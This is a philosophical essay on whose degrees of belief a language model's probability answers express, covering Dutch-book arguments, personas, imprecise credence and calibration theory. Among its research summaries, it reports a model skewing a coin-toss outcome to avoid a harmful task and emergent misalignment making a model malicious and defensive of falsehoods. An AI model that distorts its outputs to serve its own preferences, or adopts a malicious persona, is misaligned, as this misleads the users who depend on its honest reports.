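Even if altering a model's internal state changed its bets exactly as a change of belief should, the experiment would have involved only one conversation and one character. The same weights serve many other conversations, and in some of them the model would give the same event a different probability. This is a fault only if a single believer holds both probabilities. If a woman gives a rate cut 80 per cent and her neighbour gives it 30, a bookmaker can buy a bet that pays 1 on a cut from the neighbour for 0.3, sell it to the woman for 0.8, and keep 0.5 whatever happens. Neither has reasoned badly, because coherence applies only to the opinions of one believer. We therefore have to decide whose beliefs a model's answers would be before we can call them incoherent.

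There are at least five candidates, and each implies a different test.

| Candidate | Answers that would have to cohere |
|---|---|
| The trained weights | Every answer the model would give on the same evidence, in any conversation, wording or role |
| One conversation | The answers within that conversation |
| A persona | The answers given in that character, either in one conversation or in all of them |
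| The deployed product | The figures it finally reports, after any tools, memory files and averaging |
| The authors of the training text | Each author's own opinions, but not those of different authors |

### Three hypotheses and a sure loss

Goldstein argues that the weights must fail their test. Let A be a quarter-point rate cut and B a larger one, so they cannot both happen. He imagines a model that divides its probability among three hypotheses about how likely these events are.

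| | Weight | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis P1 | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| Hypothesis P2 | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Hypothesis P3 | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| Most likely answer | | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Median answer | | 20% | 20% | 30% |
| Average answer | | 21% | 25% | 46% |

Each hypothesis is coherent. When a user asks how likely A is, the model gives "30" a token probability of 0.4 and "10" and "20" 0.3 each. For "A or B", P2 and P3 both give 30 per cent, so "30" gets 0.6 and "70" gets 0.4. If the model always outputs its most probable answer, then in three separate conversations it will give 30 per cent for A, 40 per cent for B and 30 per cent for "A or B".

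Goldstein then has the model use these figures as prices for bets that each pay 100 dollars. It buys the bet on A for 30 dollars and the bet on B for 40, and sells the bet on "A or B" for 30. If A or B happens, it collects 100 dollars and owes 100, and if neither happens, no bet pays, so it loses 40 dollars either way.

Reporting the median would still lose 10 dollars. Drawing each answer at random, as most products do, would be even less reliable. Three independent draws would add up correctly only if they were 30, 40 and 70; 10, 20 and 30; or 20, 10 and 30, which happens about 17 per cent of the time.

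The averages do cohere, because 21 and 25 add up to 46. A person unsure which hypothesis gave the objective chances would calculate these averages, as Goldstein points out, and would bet on them without risk of a Dutch book. De Finetti's theorem averages over the values of θ in the same way. The model's incoherence therefore comes from the step between its probabilities and its answer, and the developer or user chooses the rule for that step. If a company asked the model each question hundreds of times and published the means, the published numbers would be coherent, although the single answers would not be. Some forecasting systems already combine answers. *Revealed Rationality* mentions one in which a supervising agent reconciles different forecasts of the same event.

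Goldstein extends the argument to preferences. Suppose a model gives a weight of 0.4 to the preference order A-B-C, and 0.2 each to B-C-A, C-A-B and C-B-A. It then chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each with a probability of 0.6. Five voters with rankings in these proportions would produce the same cycle by majority vote, although each voter's ranking is consistent. Ramsey's method could not be applied to such a model, because no scale of values can put A above B, B above C, and C above A.

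### What the argument assumes

The title of Goldstein's paper says that language models can "never" be ideally rational, but the proof depends on two assumptions. The first, which he calls semantic coherence, is that the model's token probabilities for different questions must all derive from a single set of probabilities for the propositions themselves. For example, the probability of "yes" to "Is A true?" must equal the probability of "no" to "Is A not true?". The second is that the model is uncertain enough about likelihoods that it gives every hypothesis a weight below one half. If P1 had a weight of 0.6, the most likely answers would be 30, 40 and 70, which cohere.

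A model could avoid the sure loss by giving up semantic coherence. If it has settled on "no" for both A and B, it could also put all its probability on "no" for "A or B". Goldstein replies that it would then predict text badly, because people who accept A usually accept "A or B" too. He also expects training to keep a model uncertain, because writers disagree about how likely things are and training penalises extreme predictions.

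The measurements suggest that both assumptions fail for real models. GPT-OSS-120B nearly always repeated its answers when Andrews and Sarkar asked again, even at a temperature of 1, so there were rarely several figures it was likely to give. If its probabilities had also been semantically coherent, its answers would have been more coherent than they were. Filbry and colleagues point out that the rules of probability have nothing to constrain if the numbers attach only to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves.

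The sizes of the losses also differ. Goldstein's model loses 40 dollars on bets with a total stake of 300, or 0.133 per dollar staked. That is far more than GPT-OSS-120B would have lost on average, but less than Mistral Small 3.2 would have. He may be right that no language model is perfectly coherent, but that alone would not distinguish models from people.

Models that reason before answering have another way to give coherent probabilities. Such a model can write down the three hypotheses, weight them, and report 21 per cent for A. Predicting tokens doesn't prevent it from doing the same for B and for "A or B" in other conversations. Goldstein considers a model that averages in its earlier layers and thinks training would discourage this, but a model that reasons in writing can do the averaging in the text. However, the reasoning is itself sampled, so it may settle early on different hypotheses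 in different conversations. The model may then report 30 per cent in one and 10 in another, with no sign of doubt in either. The evidence on whether reasoning improves coherence is mixed. *Revealed Rationality* cites tests in which models obeyed the axioms of expected utility substantially better when they used more reasoning tokens, but Paleka and colleagues found incoherent forecasts from models that reasoned at length.

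### One conversation as the believer

Goldstein answers his own argument by suggesting that a conversation may be an agent even if the model is not. Within one conversation, the model can read its earlier answers. If it has written 30 per cent for A and 40 per cent for B, and A and B can't both be true, a model that can apply the rules of probability has only one acceptable answer for "A or B", which is 70 per cent. Incoherence falls sharply when testers ask related questions together, which supports his reply.

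But the conversation's opinion may depend on which question the user asks first. Suppose the model always gives its most likely answer and then keeps only the hypotheses that fit what it has written. If the user first asks about A, the model answers 30 per cent, which only P1 allows, so it then gives 40 for B and 70 for "A or B". If the user first asks about "A or B", the model answers 30, which excludes P1, so it must then give 10 or 20 for A. Both conversations are coherent, but on the same evidence the first puts the probability of a cut at 70 per cent and the second puts it at 30.

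Goldstein compares this with a person who bets coherently only when they remember their earlier bets. He leaves open whether such a person has coherent beliefs that the first bet fixed, or incoherent beliefs that the memory of earlier bets overrides. On Berkovitz's reading of de Finetti, a price measures an opinion that exists before the bet, and in this example the conversation contains no opinion about "A or B" until the user has chosen a first question. If reordering the questions hardly changed the answers, the first question would not have created them.

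A conversation must also be unified enough to be one believer. The hardware does not unify it. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) explains that successive steps of a conversation may run in New York, Texas and California, and that one processor may handle many conversations at once. The philosopher Jonathan Birch concludes that the lasting conversational partner is an illusion, because only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect one step with the next.

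Beckmann and Butlin answer that much more than the transcript connects the steps that produce a model's tokens. For each token, the model computes internal records that it uses to produce later tokens. In one experiment they describe, Claude had to rhyme with "grab it", and a state representing "rabbit" became active before Claude began the next line. Later steps used that state, which shaped the words leading up to the rhyme. A degree of belief could in principle persist in the same way without appearing in the text.

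The boundary is harder to draw when a product switches models mid-conversation. The new model reads the transcript but can't use the old model's internal records, so Beckmann and Butlin count a new mind after the switch. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, instead attributes what he calls quasi-beliefs to a virtual entity that is tied to the conversation's thread and can survive the switch. The disagreement affects what a tester may expect. A new model can stay consistent with the 30 per cent that its predecessor wrote for A, but it may not share an opinion about B that its predecessor never wrote down.

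### The training text as many people's opinions

The rival hypotheses in Goldstein's example could come from the training text, which records what many people thought. For example, two commentators, an optimist and a pessimist, might write equally often about the central banks of Canada and Norway. The optimist gives each bank a 0.9 probability of cutting its rate, and the pessimist gives each 0.1. Both think the decisions are independent, so the optimist gives a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 to both banks cutting, and the pessimist gives 0.01.

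Pooling their opinions by averaging gives 0.5 for each bank and 0.41 for both. Such an average is always coherent if the individual opinions are. For incompatible events A and B, and people with weights w,

$$\bar p(A \text{ or } B) = \sum_i w_i\,[p_i(A)+p_i(B)] = \bar p(A) + \bar p(B)$$

Under the averaged probabilities, a cut in Canada is nevertheless evidence about Norway's decision, which neither commentator believes. If the decisions were independent, the probability of both would be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, but the average is 0.41.

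The order of pooling and updating also matters. Suppose Canada cuts. If we conditionalise the average, the probability for Norway rises to 0.41/0.5 = 0.82. If each commentator conditionalises first, neither changes their probability for Norway, and the average stays at 0.5.

The figure of 0.82 makes sense for someone who thinks one of the commentators is right but doesn't know which. That person should take Canada's cut as support for the optimist, whose weight rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The figure of 0.5 makes sense as the average of the commentators' current probabilities, which could appear in a survey without being anyone's degree of belief.

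Predicting text can produce the jump to 0.82 without any news from Canada. If a user writes that Canada will surely cut rates, and 90% of such sentences come from optimists, a model that continues the text well should give a higher probability to optimistic remarks about Norway. The user's sentence is evidence that the writer is an optimist, but it gives the model no information about either bank.

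Averaging also preserves coherence only if each writer's weight stays the same from question to question. In Dragonevskiy's example of the two columnists, the model gave more weight to one when the question was formal and to the other when it was chatty, so its answers conflicted even though each columnist was consistent.

If a model's probabilities express the beliefs of the people who wrote its training text, incoherence between its answers need not be a fault in anyone's beliefs. This account fits a model fresh from pretraining better than a finished product, because once developers have rewarded some answers over others, the model's probability is no longer any fixed average of what those writers thought.

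### Characters and the network that produces them

Murray Shanahan and colleagues proposed in 2023 that a chatbot is playing a role. As Goldstein recounts, they held that the model has no single fixed psychology and takes on different characters in different contexts. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives a more definite account, in which a network learns during pretraining to simulate the people in its training text, because it can't continue a story well without tracking what each character knows and wants. Later training refines one character, the Assistant, whom users talk to. Marks and colleagues are wary of attributing beliefs to the network but attribute them freely to the Assistant. On that view, the 80 per cent for a rate cut would be the Assistant's degree of belief, and the network's answers in that character would have to cohere.

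If a character in a novel says that water boils at 50°C, the novelist may have wanted her to be wrong, or may not have known better. Marks and colleagues apply this distinction to an exchange in which Claude Haiku 4.5, asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, reasoned that it was, answered that it was not, and then corrected itself. They suggest that the network represented the Assistant in conflicting ways, as someone knowledgeable and as someone who says "no" to questions that look like tricks. That may be right, but if we can blame every contradiction on a poor portrayal, no answer could ever show that the Assistant's own beliefs were incoherent.

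Another of their experiments is harder to explain in terms of a single character. A user says a coin toss will decide the model's task, which is a problem about dice if the coin lands heads and helping to poison a city's water supply if it lands tails. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue the *user's* message where the user announces the result. It wrote "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Across many versions of the experiment, the model before its later training typically gave each side about 50 per cent.

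Ramsey's method begins with a proposition whose truth the person doesn't care about, but here the outcome of the coin flip had come to matter. If the token probability were a degree of belief, it would be wishful thinking. This probability also appeared in text that the Assistant was not supposed to be writing. Perhaps the Assistant's preferences affect how the network predicts other speakers, or perhaps the network has preferences of its own. Marks and colleagues leave open how much of a chatbot's behaviour the Assistant explains. If the network is a neutral simulator, only the Assistant could be a believer. If the network is more like an actor with aims of its own, there could be two believers with different degrees of belief in the same event.

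### Whether role-playing models believe what they say

An actor playing Aristotle can say that the Sun goes round the Earth without believing it. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested whether language models also say things in character that they don't believe. They had two open models play 15 characters from the past, including Darwin, and collected false claims that each character would have accepted, such as that light waves travel through an ether. They then used probes of the models' internal states to see whether these claims scored as truer when the models were in character. On their scale, false statements average 0 and true ones average 1.

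Fine-tuning on 300 answers in character made the larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, identify itself as the character 98 per cent of the time. But it raised the average score of the character's false beliefs by only 0.05. When a user asked whether it was sure and said that many experts disagreed, the model stood by 14 per cent of these false claims, compared with 65 per cent of the claims that were both true and accepted at the time. It often withdrew a claim while still speaking as the character.

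More intensive training had larger effects. Training the model on a character's written principles and reflections about itself raised the score by 0.12, and the model then defended 62 per cent of the character's false beliefs. Sturgeon and colleagues also studied emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave maliciously in general. After this training, the score for false claims about historical atrocities rose by 0.28, and the model defended 56 per cent of a broader set of false claims.

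A briefly adopted role therefore seems a poor candidate for the believer, since something in the model still registers the role's claims as false, and the model often abandons them under mild pressure. A deeply trained character is a better candidate. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may be measuring how plausible a statement sounds, though a claim's score did help predict whether the model would defend it. The claims also concerned settled scientific questions, and a model might have no similarly fixed view, independent of its roles, about next March's interest rate. Beckmann and Butlin cite another study in which the model's internal marker for truth changed with the persona.

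### Personas across conversations

Beckmann and Butlin distinguish these shallow roles from personas, which are stable sets of dispositions that a model can return to in different conversations. Examples are the helpful assistant and the malicious character of emergent misalignment. They describe research that recorded a model's internal states while it played 275 roles. In one model, four dimensions accounted for 70 per cent of the variation in internal states that had thousands of dimensions.

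The researchers also tested how a persona lasts through a conversation. When asked "who are you?", a model that had come to describe itself as conscious called itself a "ghost in the machine" ten times out of ten. The researchers then altered the model's stored records of its own earlier replies without changing the transcript. It now called itself a language model every time, so the persona evidently depended on more than the transcript.

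This gives two possible believers. A mind could be one persona within one conversation, so that a drastic change of character would end one mind and begin another. Or it could be the persona wherever the model adopts it, so that a single assistant would be present in millions of conversations at once. The second could hold contradictory opinions, for example if two users gave it credible but conflicting reports about whether a minister had resigned. Beckmann and Butlin think this is no stranger than a person believing different things at different times, since different experiences explain the difference in both cases.

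That excuse covers conversations that supply different evidence, but not conversations that differ only in the question. Gemini 2.5 Pro received no new evidence between its two conflicting answers about a blockade of Taiwan. A persona that spans conversations must therefore pass nearly the same test as the weights, except that the role is held fixed. Andrews and Sarkar in effect ran that test, because they began every session by telling the model that it was a probabilistic forecaster.

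Comparisons with people support different answers. Phineas Gage, a railroad worker, became impulsive and irreverent after an iron rod passed through his brain, but most people regard him as the same man, partly because he kept his memories. This suggests that one believer can survive a change of persona within a conversation. Chalmers draws a parallel with the television series *Severance*, in which office workers undergo an operation that stops them from remembering their home lives at work and their work at home. If such a worker put the probability of a rate cut at 80 per cent at the office and 30 per cent at home, we might say that one person had inconsistent opinions or that two people disagreed. Each half of the worker would have years to notice and correct its own inconsistencies, whereas a conversation with a model may end after one answer.

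*Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (Keeling and Street, 2026) responds to Birch's charge that conversational characters are illusions. It argues that a character and its mind are real patterns in the conversation, not just projections by the user. If so, the character's opinions need not extend beyond that conversation.

### How much unity a believer needs

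Philosophers disagree about how consistent something must be to have beliefs. Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs if attributing them to it explains and predicts its behaviour well. In the strictest version, which Goldstein describes, the system's choices must satisfy all the axioms of decision theory. That would probably rule out people as well. A milder version allows errors. If an organism chose the best action 95 per cent of the time and acted at random otherwise, we would still predict its behaviour best by attributing beliefs and desires to it.

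Goldstein thinks language models fail even the milder version, because their token probabilities explain their answers better than beliefs and errors do. But an observer predicting a model's answer to a new question has to predict those probabilities too, and Smolin and Wilder did roughly that with a single number per case. For the best models, this gives an interpretationist some reason to treat the weights as one believer about kidney disease, but not about topics where a change of wording moves the answer by 20 points. On this theory, a model could be a single believer about some subjects and not others.

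Dispositionalists hold that to believe something is to be disposed to behave in certain ways in many possible situations. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini 2025) quotes Robert Stalnaker's version, on which a belief disposes its holder to act in ways that would satisfy their desires if the belief were true. A model's weights have dispositions even when no conversation is running, so they could have beliefs between conversations. But if they dispose the model to act on a probability of 35 per cent when a claim is described one way and 12 per cent when it is described another way, they only partly match a believer's profile. Eric Schwitzgebel, another dispositionalist, counts such partial matches as borderline cases of belief. He also includes dispositions to have conscious experiences in that profile, so on his view a model without consciousness could be a borderline believer at best.

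Representationalists look for an internal state that stands for the proposition and has the right effects. They can attribute different beliefs to different candidates. An opinion about how central banks behave would belong to the model if the weights store it and the model uses it in every conversation. An opinion based on what one user has just reported would exist only in the internal records of that conversation. Representationalists such as Jerry Fodor also require these states to interact in largely logical ways, so an account based on internal states still requires some coherence.

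Under these theories, the deployed product has the strongest claim to beliefs when it keeps written records. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss simulated characters in a town called Smallville, each consisting of a language model and a written record of observations, goals and plans. One character, whose goal was to hold a Valentine's Day party, invited the other residents, asked what they would like to do, and planned the party around their replies. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini locate the character's beliefs in sentences from its record, because the program feeds these back to the model when the character plans. They argue that such agents have beliefs and desires according to almost all the theories they consider.

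If a forecasting product stored "rate cut in March: 80 per cent" in a file, every conversation that consulted the file could start from that figure. Deleting the file would remove the opinion without changing the model's weights, which suggests that the opinion would belong to the product rather than to the model. A tester could change the 80 to 30 and see whether the product's bets changed accordingly. If they did not, the stored figure would not be the product's degree of belief.

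### A range in place of a single number

We could treat the spread of a model's conflicting answers as a single imprecise belief instead of choosing one of them. Some philosophers and statisticians allow a person's degree of belief to be a range, such as 30 to 70 per cent. Such a person has a buying price and a selling price instead of de Finetti's single fair price. They will buy a bet that pays 1 if the claim is true for 0.3 or less and sell it for 0.7 or more, but may refuse to trade at prices in between.

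Using ranges instead of single probabilities would protect Goldstein's model from its sure loss. His three hypotheses put A between 10 and 30 per cent, B between 10 and 40, and "A or B" between 30 and 70. A cautious bettor with these ranges would not pay 30 dollars for the bet on A or 40 dollars for the bet on B, and would not sell the bet on "A or B" for 30 dollars. It would accept only bets with an average profit of at least zero on every hypothesis. Any combination of those bets would also have an average profit of at least zero on every hypothesis, so it could not lose in every outcome.

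The belief would have to belong to the model as a whole, since no single conversation contains the spread. But when asked for a price, the model names one figure and trades at it. It might buy the bet on "A or B" for 70 dollars in one conversation and sell it for 30 in another, whereas someone with the imprecise belief would refuse both trades.

The spread is also an unreliable measure of imprecision. It shrinks when the user lowers the temperature. By this measure, GPT-OSS-120B would have almost precise beliefs because it rarely changed an answer, even though its answers were not quite coherent. Including reworded questions would widen the spread, but the tester would have to decide which rewordings to include.

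People with vague opinions can usually say that they are vague. A tester could prompt a model for a probability range in one conversation, compare that range with the spread of its answers across many conversations, and offer it bets at prices inside the range, which it could decline. If the range matched the spread and the model declined the bets, each conversation would show signs of the same imprecise opinion. If the model gave narrow ranges that differed between conversations, its answers would look more like those of several people who disagree.

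## What a good calibration record shows when there are no chances to match

A forecast can be checked against what happened without settling whose opinion it expresses. A tester can collect all the claims to which a system gave 70 per cent and count how many were true. The system is calibrated if 70 per cent of them were true and its other probabilities, such as 20 or 90 per cent, also match the frequencies. On de Finetti's view, none of those claims ever had a correct probability, so it is unclear what such a match shows.

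In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), the statistician Philip Dawid defines calibration using only forecasts and outcomes. Like de Finetti, he doubts that forecasters would agree on which class of similar days determines the "true" probability of rain on a given Tuesday. He prefers to treat a forecast of rain as an estimate of the outcome itself, 1 for rain and 0 for none.

### Calibration and accuracy

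In a place where it rains on 70 per cent of days, a forecaster who says "70 per cent" every morning is perfectly calibrated. This takes no skill beyond counting wet days once. De Finetti's quadratic penalty distinguishes this forecaster from better ones:

| Forecaster | Reports | Calibrated | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the climate average | 70% every day | Yes | 0.21 |
| Can tell two kinds of day apart | 90% on half the days, 50% on the rest | Yes | 0.17 |
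| Always leans the right way, but timidly | 80% before every wet day, 20% before every dry day | No | 0.04 |
| Has perfect foresight | 100% before every wet day, 0% before every dry day | Yes | 0 |

The timid forecaster is badly calibrated, since it rains every time they say 80 per cent, but anyone deciding whether to carry an umbrella should prefer them to the first two. The penalty shows why. Take all the claims that received the same report r, and let f be the share that came true. The average penalty for the group is

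$$(r-f)^2 + f(1-f)$$

The first term is zero when the group is calibrated. The second is small when nearly all the claims in the group were true or nearly all were false, so reports that separate true claims from false ones score better. Researchers call this separation "resolution". The climate forecaster has no resolution, so its second term is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21.

Van Fraassen (1983) proves in *Calibration* that a forecaster who sorts days into classes and correctly reports the frequency of rain in each class is always calibrated on those days. Even a printed table of past frequencies can therefore be calibrated.

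### A calibrated record can hide incoherence

Suppose a system forecasts the weather in Oslo and Bergen for ten days, and it rains on seven of the ten in each city. The system answers four questions every day and always gives the same answers:

| Claim | Report | Times true |
|---|---|---|
| It will rain in Oslo | 70% | 7 of 10 |
| It will not rain in Oslo | 50% | 3 of 10 |
| It will rain in Bergen | 50% | 7 of 10 |
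| It will not rain in Bergen | 30% | 3 of 10 |

Seven in 10 of the claims given 70 per cent were true, as were 3 in 10 of those given 30 per cent. The system gave 50 per cent to 20 claims, of which 3 + 7 = 10 were true. The stated probability equals the frequency of true claims in every group. Yet a bookmaker can make a sure profit of 0.4 every day by selling the system both bets on Oslo for 1.2 and paying back 1, then buying both bets on Bergen from it for 0.8 and collecting 1.

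The errors about Oslo and Bergen cancel because the tester has pooled different kinds of claim. Van Fraassen, who gives a similar example, therefore requires calibration for each kind of claim separately. The system fails by that standard, because it gave "no rain in Oslo" a probability of 50 per cent, but the claim was true 30 per cent of the time.

He also shows how a forecaster might give incoherent probabilities while using only sound statistics. Someone in Toronto looks up how often rain or snow falls there and puts the probability of precipitation today at one in five. Then they see a cold, overcast December sky and put the probability of snow at one in three. Both figures may be correct frequencies, one for all days and the other for days like this one. But snow is a kind of precipitation, so it can't be more probable than precipitation. A language model that answers the two questions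 in separate contexts could easily base its answers on different classes of cases in the same way.

Van Fraassen then uses calibration to argue for coherence without appealing to bets. He calls a set of judgements potentially calibrated if the forecaster could come as close as you like to perfect calibration in some imagined, larger set of cases that the forecaster would judge alike. He proves that judgements are potentially calibrated if and only if they obey the rules of probability. The Oslo weather forecaster's judgements are not potentially calibrated, because no possible run of days could have rain on 70 per cent of them and no rain on 50 per cent. But potential calibration requires only that success be possible. De Finetti's numerologist, who gives the number 7 a probability of 9/10, is also potentially calibrated, because there could be a lottery in which 7 comes up nine times in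 ten.

Calibration and coherence do not always go together in real systems either. Jev's developer describes it as trained for calibrated decisions, yet its probabilities for three exclusive labels added up to 1.14. Li and colleagues also cite research in which reducing a model's calibration error left its incoherence unchanged.

### Why a coherent forecaster expects to be calibrated

Although a calibrated forecaster may be incoherent, a coherent one is bound to expect calibration under certain conditions. Dawid considers someone who forecasts rain for the next day and learns the outcome before making another forecast. Let p be the forecast for a given day, and let Y be 1 if it rains and 0 if it does not. A person whose probability for rain is p expects Y to equal p on average, so they expect the difference Y − p to be zero on average, whatever has happened on earlier days. Positive and negative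 differences should therefore cancel out over time. Dawid's theorem states that

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(Y_i - p_i) \;\to\; 0$$

as the number of days k grows, and that the forecaster must give this a probability of 1.

The forecaster's own probabilities also limit how far the average difference is likely to be from zero after k days. Each difference has a variance of at most 1/4, and the forecaster regards the differences as uncorrelated, so the standard deviation of their average is at most 1/(2√k). That is 5 percentage points over 100 days and half a percentage point over 10,000.

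The theorem also covers any selection of days, as long as the selection rule uses only what the forecaster knew beforehand. A tester may pick days with a forecast of about 70 per cent, Mondays, or days after rain, but not the days that turned out dry. Checking calibration on such selections is a much stricter test than checking it overall. A person who judges the results of the machine that alternates between success and failure to be exchangeable will soon give every trial a probability of about one half, and half the trials succeed. But all the trials that follow a failure succeed, though the person had been certain that the success rate among them would match the forecasts in the long run.

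Dawid found this certainty disturbing. He imagined a forecaster who each day names a temperature that they think tomorrow's maximum is as likely to exceed as not. After many years, 80 per cent of the maxima have exceeded the temperature named. A coherent forecaster can't respond by naming higher temperatures, though common sense suggests they should. They already knew their record when they chose today's figure, so if they now raise it because of the record, the first figure was never their real opinion. They must go on giving zero probability to being miscalibrated in the long run, however bad the record gets.

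This conflicts with Cromwell's rule, which forbids giving a probability of zero to anything that might realistically happen. Dawid found the rule compelling, and he wrote that his confidence in the universal applicability of coherence was "shaken".

The statistician Joseph Kadane, in a comment printed with Dawid's paper, accepted the theorem but didn't share the worry. The theorem describes someone who has settled in advance how they would respond to anything they might learn, including meteorological theories that nobody has thought of yet, and no person can do this. Kadane also pointed out that a finite record can't contradict a belief about an infinite one, so it is unclear when the forecaster should conclude that something has gone wrong. The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld argued in 1985 that, since every coherent forecaster is sure of being calibrated in the long run, the prospect of long-run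 calibration gives no reason to prefer one coherent opinion to another. *The calibration question* (1984) goes further and denies that a limiting frequency is relevant to the probability of a single event.

Kadane's reply seems right about people, who revise their whole way of thinking about a subject when their forecasts keep failing. But he concedes that coherence alone does not require them to. Some further judgement has to prompt the revision, which is close to Dawid's point.

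### Forecasters who are calibrated whatever happens

Dawid thought that forecasters would be justified in being certain of their own calibration if their method guaranteed it against every possible sequence of outcomes. He doubted that such a method existed but did not rule it out. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, showed that there is none by describing weather that depends on the forecast. When the forecast is 50 per cent or less, the probability of rain is 50 points higher than the forecast. When the forecast is above 50 per cent, the probability of rain is 100 minus the forecast. So when the forecast is 30 per cent, it rains 80 times in 100, and when the forecast is 90 per cent, it rains 10 times in 100. No coherent set of opinions fixed in advance would be calibrated in such weather.

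Game theorists later showed that a forecaster who chooses each report partly at random can be calibrated in the long run against any sequence of outcomes, even one chosen by such an opponent, provided that the opponent can't predict the random choice. The procedure needs only the forecaster's own past reports and their outcomes. Someone who knew no meteorology could follow it, so even perfect long-run calibration does not prove that a forecaster knows anything about the weather.

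### How the theorem applies to a language model

Kadane's objection has less force against a language model than against a person. The model's weights already fix a probability for every token after every possible text, and as the model processes a text, it receives each token before giving probabilities for the next. It is therefore the kind of forecaster that Dawid describes. But the theorem establishes only that the model would be calibrated according to its own probabilities. For text that the model itself generates at a temperature of 1, this is trivially true. Tokens with a probability of 30 per cent turn up 30 per cent of the time because the program samples them with that probability. It doesn't follow that the model is calibrated on text that people wrote, let alone in its forecasts of interest rates.

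A model that states percentages in separate conversations never learns how its earlier forecasts turned out. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) report in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* that a coherent person who receives no such feedback expects to be calibrated only under a further condition. For example, suppose a person is certain that 100 central banks will either all cut their rates in March or all hold them, and finds the two equally likely. They coherently give each bank a 50 per cent probability of cutting. But they expect either all 100 banks to cut or none to, so they are certain that they will be badly calibrated on this batch.

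Testers often ask models about many related events at once, such as the results of one election in different districts. A single mistaken or lucky forecast can affect every answer in such a batch, so the number of questions exaggerates how much evidence a good or poor record provides.

### What a believer in chances can add

David Lewis held that there are both degrees of belief and objective chances, and in 1980 he proposed a rule connecting them. The Principal Principle, as Lewis calls it in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance*, is

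$$C(A \mid X E) = x$$

Here C is any reasonable set of initial degrees of belief, X is the proposition that the chance of A at a given time is x, and E is any other admissible evidence. Evidence is admissible, roughly, if it bears on A only by bearing on A's chance. If someone is sure that the chance of heads is 50 per cent, the results of earlier tosses are admissible and should not change their degree of belief in heads. A report from a witness who saw the coin land is inadmissible, and should change it a lot.

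A person who is unsure of the chance should average the possible chances, weighting each by their degree of belief in it. In Lewis's example, someone believes to degree 0.27 that the chance of heads is 50 per cent, to degree 0.22 that it is 35 per cent, and to degree 0.51 that it is 80 per cent. Their degree of belief in heads should be 0.27 × 0.50 + 0.22 × 0.35 + 0.51 × 0.80, or 0.62.

The principle also explains how frequencies can be evidence about chances. Suppose this person sees eight heads in ten tosses. The probability of exactly eight heads is 0.044 if the chance is 50 per cent, 0.004 if it is 35 per cent, and 0.302 if it is 80 per cent. By Bayes' rule, their degree of belief in the 80 per cent hypothesis rises from 0.51 to 0.92, and their degree of belief that the next toss will land heads rises from 0.62 to 0.78.

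Even if chances exist, a calibrated record does not show that a system has estimated them correctly. If a system gives 70 per cent to each of 100 claims, half of which have a chance of 40 per cent and half a chance of 100 per cent, about 70 of the claims will come true, although every report was 30 points away from the chance. Correct estimates also don't guarantee that the observed frequency will match the reports exactly. If ten independent claims each have a chance of 70 per cent, exactly seven come true only 27 per cent of the time.

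The tester can sort the 100 claims by each feature that seems relevant and check whether about 70 per cent are true in each subgroup. If a feature separates the claims that were bound to come true from the rest, the reports did not reflect relevant information. If no feature makes a difference, the hypothesis of unequal chances loses support, at least for the features the tester has thought of.

De Finetti rejected the idea that a degree of belief is a guess about an objective probability, as Berkovitz explains, so for him a calibration record can't show that the system's guesses were good. The record matters because a user may judge the system's next 70 per cent claim exchangeable with its earlier ones and let the earlier outcomes guide their opinion. That judgement depends on which earlier claims the user groups with the new one. Suppose a system gave 70 per cent to 100 medical claims,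 of which 90 were true, and to 100 claims about sport, of which 50 were true. Overall, 140 of the 200 claims were true, which is exactly 70 per cent. But someone who wants to know about a new medical claim should probably believe it to a degree near 0.9. Lewis would sort the claims by subject because the medical ones had higher chances, and de Finetti could recommend the same sorting because the user no longer treats medical and sporting claims as exchangeable.

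Lewis and de Finetti disagree about whether a single report can be wrong. If an atom has a 50 per cent chance of decaying within a year and a system says 80 per cent, Lewis can call the report wrong whether or not the atom decays. De Finetti can only say that he and nearly everyone else who knows the frequencies for such atoms would give another number. Lewis can also use stable chances to explain why a good record tends to continue, whereas de Finetti has to start from the user's expectation that it will. These advantages matter in physics, but they help less with a language model, because its reports often match the frequencies for a more obvious reason, which is that somebody trained it until they did.

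### How well calibrated current models are

Keeling and Street recount that in 2022 Saurav Kadavath and colleagues tested models for calibration, both by asking the models how confident they were and by estimating their confidence from token probabilities.

By the summer of 2026 some leading models were close to calibrated on average. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), models judged whether portraits were real or generated and stated their confidence. Most of the models tested in June were overconfident. Llama 4 Maverick was 87.5 per cent confident on average but was right 58.3 per cent of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the leading models tested in July, was overconfident by only 0.1 percentage points.

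A forecaster who always repeats the climate average also has no gap between average confidence and accuracy. The study therefore also measured resolution, the difference between a model's confidence when it was right and when it was wrong. The best June model was 7.8 points more confident when right, and the best July model 12.4 points. Both measures had improved, but a model's confidence was still only a little help in deciding which of its judgements to trust.

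Other tests give more mixed results. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) put 200 private multiple-choice questions to 15 models and scored their stated confidence with the quadratic penalty. Two models did better than the human tester. More reasoning and larger size generally helped, but newer models were not always better, and the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Several models with reasonable accuracy did worse than a "calibrated-random" baseline, which can happen when a model is overconfident. On questions with four options, guessing at random and always reporting 25 per cent gives an average penalty of 0.19, while answering 75 per cent of the questions correctly but always reporting 100 per cent gives 0.25.

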